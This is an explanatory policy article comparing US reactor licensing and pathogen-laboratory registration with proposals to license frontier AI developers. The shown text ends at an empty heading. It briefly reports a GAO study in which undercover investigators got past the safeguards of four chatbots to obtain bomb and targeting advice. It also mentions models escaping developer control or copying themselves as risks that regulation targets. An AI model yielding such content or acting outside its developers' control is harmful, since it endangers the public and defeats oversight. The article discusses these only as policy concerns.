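# Reactor Licensing and Select-Agent Registration as Models for Licensing Frontier AI Developers

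## What a facility license is and why it is proposed for AI

A facility license is government permission to run a particular installation, such as a nuclear reactor, that would otherwise be illegal to run. In the United States, every commercial power reactor needs one. Laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens also need one, with some exemptions, although the legal term is "registration". Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and company executives have proposed similar requirements for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No federal license for these developers exists so far.

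The proposals are based on an analogy between an AI company and a reactor or pathogen laboratory, each being a single place where a catastrophe could start. Regulators have licensed reactors and registered pathogen laboratories for decades, sometimes poorly, and their record allows a closer comparison than the analogy alone.

### Permission before activity

Most businesses can open without prior approval and answer afterwards for whatever goes wrong. Licensing requires approval first. For reactors, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* makes it unlawful to manufacture, acquire, possess, use, import or export a "utilization facility" (the statutory term that includes reactors) except under a license and in accordance with it. Possession alone is enough to break this rule, so a company that built a reactor without a license would be in breach even if it never sold any electricity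 from it.

A facility license carries conditions. Before a reactor may run, the federal commission in charge must find that it was built as the application described and will operate according to the statute and the rules. The conditions can change later, because the U.S. Code makes every license subject to amendment when Congress amends the statute or the commission amends its regulations. Inspectors check that the licensee complies with the license's conditions.

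Finally, the commission may revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, for a failure to build or operate as the license requires, or for a breach of any regulation. It may also revoke a license, even if the licensee has broken no rule, when an inspection or report reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the license at the start. Ordinarily the commission must first give the licensee written notice and a chance to comply. After revocation it can repossess the nuclear fuel, and in cases of extreme importance to defense or public safety it can enter the plant and operate it, paying compensation to the owner.

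The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, counts permits, certificates, approvals and registrations as licenses. A requirement is in effect a license if no one may begin the activity until the agency agrees. The certificate for pathogen laboratories meets this test. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, explains in its annual report for 2024 that it issues the certificate only after a site inspection, and that a laboratory needs the certificate to acquire the regulated material.

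Governments also have tools that are weaker or act later. A reporting duty allows an activity but requires whoever does it to inform the government. For example, an unregistered hospital laboratory needs no permission to test a patient's sample, but it must notify the select-agent program if it identifies a listed pathogen. Product certification approves a design without deciding who will use it or where. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes how a reactor vendor can have a design certified, and how a utility can then cite that certification when it applies for the license it still needs. Liability applies only after harm, when a court orders the company responsible to pay.

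### Why the law attaches to the site

Most dangerous products do their damage a little at a time, across many units. If a car model has bad brakes, regulators can watch the accident figures, order a recall and leave damages to the courts. This works because no single car can do very much harm and because regulators can see from early accidents that more are likely.

There is no such series of small warnings with a reactor. The first serious accident may be the one regulators wanted to prevent, and the damage could exceed what the owner can pay, which weakens liability both as compensation and as a deterrent. Having few reactors makes little difference, because a country with one plant upwind of a large city needs that plant to be safe, whatever the average safety of its plants.

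The accident at Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor about 30 miles from Detroit, is a useful case because it did not end in disaster. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) recount that a fault in the circulation of the sodium coolant caused 2 of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies to melt, but no radiation escaped. They write for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that wants more nuclear power, and they consider the title of a later book on the incident, *We Almost Lost Detroit*, sensationalist. Even on their reading, though, the safety of the area depended on whether the layers of protection at this one plant would hold, and only an examination of the plant could settle that.

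A pathogen laboratory resembles a reactor in that a single incident could harm many people, since one escape or theft could start an outbreak. But the hazard is less confined to the building, because a virus multiplies and a vial fits in a pocket. The rules for laboratories therefore cover the material and the people as well. The Federal Select Agent Program must approve each transfer of a listed agent in advance, and it approved 231 in 2024. At the end of that year, 8,902 people had clearance to handle listed agents after an FBI records check.

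### The reactor regime

Until 1954 nuclear technology in the United States was a military matter under the Atomic Energy Commission, a government body. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened the technology to private companies and introduced the licensing requirement described above. The act also gave the commission the conflicting roles of encouraging the new industry and regulating it, which Congress came to see as a problem.

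Longstreth and colleagues report that in the 1960s the commission's licensing and inspection caseload rose sixfold while its staff grew by only half. Supporters of nuclear power complained that licenses came too slowly, and critics complained that the safety rules were too weak. Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which split the commission. A new research agency, a predecessor of today's Department of Energy, took over the promotion of nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975, took over safety.

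The NRC regulates a plant from design and construction through operation and dismantling. Its legal standard, as the National Academies put it, is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". This standard leaves much to judgment and does not require an applicant to prove that an accident is impossible.

The reactor licensing regime covers a modest number of sites. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States* gives 94 operating commercial reactors at 54 plants in 28 states as of March 2026. The NRC reports the same totals and counts 21 parent companies. Anyone can look up the reactors in the NRC's *List of Power Reactor Units*, which lists the Ginna reactor, for example, with its license number, operator and location 20 miles northeast of Rochester, New York.

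The count of 94 operating reactors leaves out at least one site that already has fuel to look after, the Palisades plant in Michigan. Palisades closed for decommissioning, and its owner, Holtec, is now bringing it back. On 30 November 2026, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that Holtec had finished loading the fuel and that the plant was in cold shutdown, meaning that the reactor has fuel in it but is not running. Loading had paused in September after a fuel assembly tilted.

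Nuclear licensing is also changing. Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to review all its rules and guidance, and by July 2026 Longstreth and colleagues counted more than 25 resulting rulemakings under way. A proposal to regulate AI "like nuclear power" therefore needs to specify which version of nuclear regulation it would follow.

### The pathogen regime

Laboratories that work with microbes do so at one of four biosafety levels, each a set of protective measures matched to the danger of the work:

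- Biosafety level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill. An ordinary bench and a sink will do.
- Biosafety level 2 is for organisms that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella. Staff limit access to the room and use enclosed cabinets for procedures that might splash or spray.
- Biosafety level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when someone breathes them in, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis. The laboratory has two sets of doors, and its ventilation draws air inwards.
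- Biosafety level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus, which are often fatal and hard to treat. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through fully sealed cabinets.

"High-containment laboratory" is the common term for a laboratory at level 3 or 4. The level describes the room and the working practices, but whether a laboratory must register depends on whether it handles anything on a federal list of "select agents", which includes the agents of anthrax, plague and smallpox and toxins such as ricin. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is not on the list, so a level 3 laboratory that studies only that bacterium needs no certificate.

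Congress first acted on these materials in 1996, in an anti-terrorism statute. It found that "the transfer and possession of potentially hazardous biological agents should be regulated", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (2010). The rules that followed covered only transfers. A laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, if it shipped or received a listed agent, but not if it only kept one it already had, such as anthrax.

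In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, and five people died. Investigators needed to know which laboratories held the bacterium, but they could not get a complete list from registrations under the transfer rules, because a laboratory could hold it without having to register.

Congress closed that gap the following year with the law usually called the Bioterrorism Act. The U.S. Congress' *Conference Report* (2002) on the bill shows that the Act moved the 1996 provisions into the main public health statute and amended them. From then on, a laboratory had to register to possess or use a select agent, as well as to transfer one. The CDC oversees agents that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and plants, and the two share oversight of those that threaten both people and animals.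 Together they run the Federal Select Agent Program, which dates from 2003.

At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered entities. An entity is an institution, such as a university or company, and may have several laboratories. Universities and colleges made up 36% of the total, state and local government bodies 29% and commercial firms 17%. Of the 230 entities, 181 had approval to work at biosafety level 3 and 8 at level 4. The total has gradually fallen since 2015. The program publishes these figures without naming the institutions, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular institution is registered, as they can with reactors.

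The program also reports that since 2003 work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public. This record is encouraging, but it comes from the program itself and covers only the laboratories it regulates.

### The AI developer as a site

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output fits a very large set of examples. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers measure the computing used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The largest training runs have passed 10^25 FLOP. After training, the developer may begin internal deployment, which means using the model inside the company, for example to write software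 or run experiments. This can happen before the model is released to the public or without it ever being released.

The argument for a license starts from the fact that few companies can afford training on that scale. Its supporters expect the most capable models to be able to significantly help someone make a biological weapon, to break into important computer systems, or to act outside their developers' control. If they are right, one careless developer could cause a catastrophe however careful the others were. This could happen through theft of the weights or a failure during internal deployment, before the company had sold anything, and nobody can recall weights once copies circulate. A rule that applied only on public release would come too late, for much the same reason that reactor law begins with possession rather than the sale of electricity.

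No federal agency keeps a count of frontier developers, because they do not need a federal license. The term usually refers to the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and a legal definition might add several more. That is fewer than the 21 parent companies behind the reactors and far fewer than the 230 entities registered to handle select agents, so licensing them looks manageable on numbers alone.

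There are substantial objections to the proposal. Some critics argue that nobody has shown that a model can cause a disaster of this kind, so a license would impose heavy costs to prevent a conjectural harm. Others accept the danger but doubt that it can be tied to a particular facility. A developer can spread training over several data centers and rent them from other firms, and much of the possible harm would occur on a customer's computers. The number of capable developers may also grow, a problem that nuclear regulators have not faced to a comparable degree. As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing, so in a few years a mid-sized firm may be able to train a model that only the largest companies can train today.

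These objections weaken the case for copying reactor licensing more than the case for copying the rules for pathogen laboratories. Like pathogens, model weights can multiply and leave a building unnoticed, and a small holder may be as dangerous as a large one. The select-agent rules were written for this kind of hazard. But they assume that experts already know which organisms are dangerous, and a new AI model isn't on any list. Someone has to examine it and decide, which is closer to what the NRC does with an unfamiliar reactor design. An AI license would probably have to combine elements of both systems.

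### Three tests for a licensing regime

The first test of a licensing regime is whether it covers every site. The 1996 transfer rules failed this test because a laboratory could hold anthrax without appearing on any register. An AI license would pass only if it covered every company with a sufficiently dangerous model, including any that used the model only internally.

Licensing also requires a regulator that can judge safety. The National Academies stress that a reactor applicant must supply detailed analyses backed by test data, and that the NRC must examine the applicant's claims independently. They also note that rules written for conventional water-cooled reactors may not suit newer designs. An AI agency would face a harder version of this problem from the start, because it would have no long-established design to base its rules on.

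The last test is whether the regulator will stop a licensee. Before the Fermi 1 reactor was built, the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety found that "there was insufficient information" to conclude that the plant could operate safely. The commission granted the construction permit anyway. An AI regulator would need to be willing to refuse or suspend permission for a model that a company had already spent heavily on, based on evidence the company would dispute.

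## What has been proposed for frontier AI developers

Many proposals for frontier AI use the word "license", but few would require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. Some would license the auditors who examine developers. Others would let companies train and release models without approval, but allow officials to shut a model down in an emergency. Proposals that required prior approval were prominent in 2023, but most of the bills under discussion in Congress in late 2026 rely on audits, reports and emergency powers.

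### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted audits by outside experts and tests for particular dangers, such as whether a model could copy itself to other computers. This would have been a true license, but Altman did not specify the scale at which it would apply, or whether a company would need permission to train a model or only to release it.

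Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that September. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license from it. As a condition of the license, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body could also audit the companies.

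*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread quickly to people who will misuse it. It proposes safety standards, a requirement that developers register with and report to the government, and a way to enforce the standards. An authority could punish developers that break them, or the law could require a license to deploy a model widely, and potentially to develop one. The paper describes licensing as suitable only for the riskiest AI work.

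### Separate licenses for hardware, training and deployment

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages and considers a license for each. He uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where frontier training takes place. OpenAI would need a development license to train a model there, then a deployment license to offer the finished model to customers.

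Reactor law long worked similarly, requiring a permit to build a plant and a later license to run it. The hardware license also partly addresses the objection that an AI developer has no fixed site, because each firm renting out computers would need approval for its own data center, whoever trained a model there.

Smith's licenses would carry security conditions at every stage, such as limits on who can access the model weights, because a rival state could steal an unreleased model from a poorly secured data center. Developers would have to test models at regular intervals during training, before deployment, and continuously after it. To get the deployment license, a company would have to show that its model behaved safely and deal with any problems the tests found.

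This last condition is the hardest to apply. Smith describes the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy and notes that leading developers have discovered safety problems after release. A regulator could therefore grant a license based on tests that had missed something important. This is a reason to keep monitoring the model afterwards, as Smith proposes, but it also means his deployment license would give less assurance than its name suggests.

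He also offers simpler versions. The law could require a single license before training begins, with conditions that last through deployment. Or it could require a license only for deployment, and make the company show that it had trained the model safely in order to get one. The second version would involve fewer applications, but the review would come too late if someone had already stolen the weights.

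Smith gives internal deployment too little attention. He defines deployment as putting a model to use for its intended purpose, but in his example the license covers use by customers. On that reading, a company that let only its own programmers use a new model would not need a deployment license. A statute could fix this by counting internal use as deployment.

### Conditions on release

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in 2025 with S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, no one could deploy an advanced system unless its developer complied with the program's participation rules. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that did not take part, or that deployed a system without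 complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

If S. 2938's ban on release depends on whether a developer takes part in testing and not on how its model performs, the bill would make testing mandatory without requiring a model to pass. A company could cooperate fully, receive alarming results and still release the model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the arrangement as "pre-market approvals" by an energy agency, which would then be too strong. The bill could still lead to a license later, because the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

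Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, wants a stricter condition. She told NHPR that her legislative plans include a ban on releasing new models unless companies prove that they have safeguards against the models' use in planning violence or terrorist attacks (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026). This would amount to a license if an official had to accept the proof before release. But it would cover only a narrow set of harms and would not apply to models that a company used only internally.

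Hassan relies on a study she requested from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. By her account, four undercover investigators posed as attackers on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got past the safeguards of each within about 12 hours. They obtained instructions for building a bomb and advice on targets and timing. This is good evidence that attackers can get past the safeguards, but weaker evidence of how much the models add to what a determined attacker could find elsewhere.

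### Audits with an emergency stop

The Great American AI Act, the most developed bill in the House, includes licenses, but not for AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and submit to audits by independent organizations under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI models for three years.

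In July the two introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, the duties would increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report incidents, and the larger ones would also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The post calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", though it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

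The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than the AI developers they audit. The equivalent for nuclear power would be to license private inspection firms and let utilities start their reactors without government permission. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill and welcomes the government's power to revoke the license of an auditor whose work proves unreliable. But it wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

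Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to report it.

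The department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

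This draft differs most clearly from reactor licensing in who bears the burden of proof. A reactor applicant must show that its plant is safe enough, so missing evidence is a reason to refuse. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge, so missing evidence would favor the developer. If nobody could tell whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, the department would struggle to make its case, and the company could release the model.

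Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticizes the draft's conditions for halting a model as too narrow. The headline makes them sound narrower than they are, because a risk of serious injuries or large financial losses would also count, and no deaths would have to occur first. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies that it had advocated since June.

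The government has already halted models without any such procedure. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) recounts that on 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Anthropic disputed the grounds and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman criticizes both sides for making up the rules as they went along. Her account supports a fixed procedure, but Congress could provide one without requiring a license.

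Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October that concentrates on testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the points as principles for Congress and the executive branch. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards. Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and auditors would check compliance. The framework has no legislative text, and a committee aide said that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations. Whether the framework would amount to licensing depends on what happens to a model that fails a test.

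The ATOMIC Act would create a testing program for AI models rather than a licensing system like the one for nuclear reactors. AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) records that Representative Celeste Maloy's bill reached the House on 27 July. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, would test advanced models for nuclear risks, such as revealing sensitive weapons information. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* adds that the largest developers would have to give the testers secure access, and that the program would report to Congress each year for seven years. In KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), an aide to Maloy described the testing as research and said, "That's not putting guardrails on it."

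Some senators have discussed stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which is stricter than licensing because no applicant could qualify.

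### A framework modeled on nuclear and pathogen rules

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, draws directly on the rules for nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. It proposes a common scale of AI hazards, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and on biosafety levels. NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

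One paper proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, as is done in the oversight of nuclear plants and large banks. The examiners would deal only with national security and have no say over business decisions or what a model may discuss. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the paper also proposes independent testing before deployment and civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

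The paper does not propose a license, and the systems it borrows for its hazard scale are not licenses either. The Energy Department uses its hazard categories for nuclear sites that it oversees itself, and a laboratory's biosafety level does not determine whether it must register. The paper copies the grading and the on-site examiners but does not require developers to get permission, and it does not explain who could stop a developer that ignored the examiners' findings.

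### California's recommendations

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. He offered the 85-page plan as a template for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Under the plan's main proposals, as listed by Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now write for themselves, and companies would undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. State officials could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

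Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) explains that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they could shut those systems down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The state would license auditors and might also assign them to companies.

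These recommendations would cover more of a developer's work than most of the federal bills, because testing would begin during training. They would not amount to a license, because the developer could keep working while the auditors tested. The legislature could create a license requirement by forbidding a company to start the next stage until its model had passed. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

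### Duties already in law

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, requires companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence so that government bodies can check their claims. The paper defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that may soon be out of date. A newer law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess models.

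Singer and colleagues add that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. None of these states requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate and secure the models, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company or demand that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the company does not need the Commission's approval before release.

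Other governments may add their own duties. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without draft legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in Britain's rules, including safety evidence before release, controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to stop.

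The United States has two voluntary federal arrangements. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord in September that provides for internal and external safety auditors. An executive order from June asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. This somewhat resembles a license review, but a company may decline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the criteria are confidential and that nobody has to disclose the results, or even whether a company took part.

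### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus.

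Lawmakers have not yet agreed on a bill since the elections. On 4 December, AP reported no clear consensus on what final legislation should contain. The leading ideas were federal standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency rules. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a new select committee, but WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that other senators, including incoming committee chairs, have not committed to the idea.

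A strict licensing bill would also have to survive a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding the president would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favors strong regulation, sees better prospects for narrower measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

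The industry's requests have also changed. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for common transparency rules, government evaluation before deployment and support for independent assessments. Such an evaluation could form part of a license, but only if the company could not deploy its model until it received a favorable result.

### Which proposals are licenses

The table compares the main proposals.

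| Proposal | Is prior permission needed? | Who examines? | Who can stop the activity? | Does it reach training and internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | Yes, above a set scale | New agency and outside auditors | The agency | Left open |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Yes | Independent oversight body | The oversight body | Covers development; internal use unclear |
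| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Under one option | Regulator and outside experts | The regulator | Training possibly; internal use unclear |
| Smith (2024) | Yes, at up to three stages | Licensing agency | The agency | Training yes; internal use depends on the definition of deployment |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Must join testing program before deployment | Energy Department | No case-by-case power; law bans deployment without compliance | Testers can obtain code and weights; ban applies at deployment |
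| FRONTIER Act (2026) | No | Licensed private auditors | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Development yes; internal use unclear |
| ATOMIC Act (2026) | No | Energy Department laboratories | No one under the program | Testing before public release, for nuclear risks only |
| Cantwell's framework (2026) | Undecided | Government and outside testers | Undecided | Continuous testing; stages undecided |
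| Anthropic's draft (2026) | No | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Halt covers release or use; training unclear |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) | No | Federal examiners inside companies | Not stated | Reviews safeguards while companies build models |
| California's recommendations (2026) | No | State-licensed auditors | State officials, in an emergency | Training yes; internal use through testing during development |
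| Hassan's proposal (2026) | Yes, for release | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | No |

Altman's proposal, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Smith's scheme and the stricter option in Anderljung and colleagues' paper are licensing regimes. Hassan's proposal would also be one if an agency had to approve the company's proof. S. 2938 is a borderline case, because it sets a condition for deployment but no standard for the model to meet. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and California's recommendations are audit regimes with an emergency stop. Cantwell's framework and the unsigned November paper provide for testing or inspection but don't settle who could halt a model. The ATOMIC Act is a research program with compulsory access. The state laws enacted so far are mainly disclosure regimes.

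The difference between licensing and an audit regime with an emergency stop matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A company that needs a license must wait for the agency to finish its review, while a company under the audit regime can go ahead, leaving the public dependent on officials to notice the danger and prove it in time.

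## What triggers the duty to hold a license

A licensing law must specify who needs a license. The trigger can be a kind of machine, a quantity of material, presence on a list or a measured capability. Nuclear law relies on machines and quantities, and select-agent law relies on a list. Most AI laws so far use a quantity, the amount of computing used to train a model, but this indicates danger much less reliably than the weight of plutonium does.

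### A kind of machine

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.2 Definitions* defines a nuclear reactor as any apparatus, other than a weapon, "designed or used to sustain nuclear fission in a self-supporting chain reaction". The definition sets no minimum power, so a small training reactor at a college needs a license just as a power plant does. A utility that has run reactors for decades without an accident still needs a license for its next one.

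The duty begins well before the reactor runs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.10 License required; limited work authorization* lets a company clear, excavate, and fence a site without permission, but not drive piles or lay foundations for the parts of the plant that matter to safety. The NRC can authorize some of this work early. The company then builds at its own risk, and the officer presiding over a contested hearing may not consider the money already spent. An AI license that applied before training would have a similar advantage, because the regulator would decide before the developer had paid for the model.

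Definitions of this kind can fail to cover new designs. One type of assembly needs a particle accelerator to sustain fission, so its chain reaction is not self-supporting and it is not legally a reactor. The NRC brought one such machine under its facility rules by adding the application's docket number to the definition. It needed no new statute because the Atomic Energy Act lets the commission alter the definition.

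Nuclear News' *NRC opens comment period for fusion regulatory changes* (2026) reports that the commissioners considered three options in 2023 for regulating fusion machines, which join light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. They chose the existing rules for byproduct material, a legal class of radioactive material that includes by-products of nuclear processes. Under the rule proposed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a fusion plant would need a license, but not a reactor license. According to Mondaq's *Fusion Update NRC Publishes Proposed Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, 39 "Agreement States" had taken over much of the licensing of radioactive materials from the federal government by February 2026, and they would probably license many fusion plants. The legal category therefore determines both whether a company faces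 a regulator and which one.

### A quantity of material

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 150.10 Persons exempt* uses weight limits to exempt most people in Agreement States from NRC licensing if they hold too little fissile material, the material that can sustain a chain reaction, to form a critical mass, the amount needed for such a reaction. The states license many of these materials themselves, so someone exempt from NRC licensing may still need a state license.

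The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 150.11 Critical mass* sets the limits at 350 grams of uranium-235 (counting only that isotope within enriched uranium), 200 grams of uranium-233 and 200 grams of plutonium. Someone who holds more than one of these materials has to divide each quantity by its limit and add up the fractions. The total may not exceed 1. The regulation gives an example with 175 grams of uranium-235 and 50 grams of each of the others:

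175/350 + 50/200 + 50/200 = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1

This holder is exactly at the limit and keeps the exemption, but would lose it with one more gram of plutonium, which would bring the total to 1.005. Without the formula, a laboratory could hold 300 grams of uranium-235 and 150 grams of each of the others and stay below every separate limit, although its fractions add up to about 2.36.

The rule also counts everything the holder is authorized to keep at a site at any one time, even if the holder has less on hand. The NRC's predecessor wrote these limits in the 1960s, and the section has not changed since 1965. It has not needed to, because plutonium's fissile properties do not change.

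### A named list

Select-agent law lists microbes by name because no single measurement captures how dangerous a microbe is. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the health secretary must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines work against it. The secretary may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. In practice, the CDC also considers factors such as how long the agent survives in air, how easy it is to produce, and how easily someone could alter its genes.

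The law requires a review at least every two years, but the latest revision took almost five. The CDC asked for comments in March 2020, and an advisory committee of federal experts met seven times that year to consider them. The proposed rule followed in January 2024 and the final rule that December. The changes took effect on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

The revision removed five agents. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock and can cause a long fever in people. APHIS (2024), the branch of the Department of Agriculture that helps run the program, names the other two as African horse sickness virus and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, which attacks maize. The CDC removed *Brucella* because it kills few people, rarely passes between them and responds to treatment. Researchers and livestock groups had also complained that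 the listing held back work on vaccines and diagnostic tests and discouraged scientists from entering the field. An overly broad list imposes burdens, and in this case they fell partly on people trying to control the disease.

The CDC added no new agents in this revision. It considered adding four hantaviruses but decided against it, partly because they seldom spread directly between people. It moved Nipah virus, which kills an estimated 40% to 100% of the people it infects, into Tier 1, the group of agents that require the most security. Nine of the ten comments on that change opposed it.

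The select-agent list also contains some quantity rules. The revision raised from 100 to 200 milligrams the amount of conotoxin, a poison found in cone snails, that a laboratory may hold without regulation. The CDC relied on Department of Homeland Security models of how much toxin an attacker would need, but AI thresholds have no comparable basis.

### DNA that matches no name

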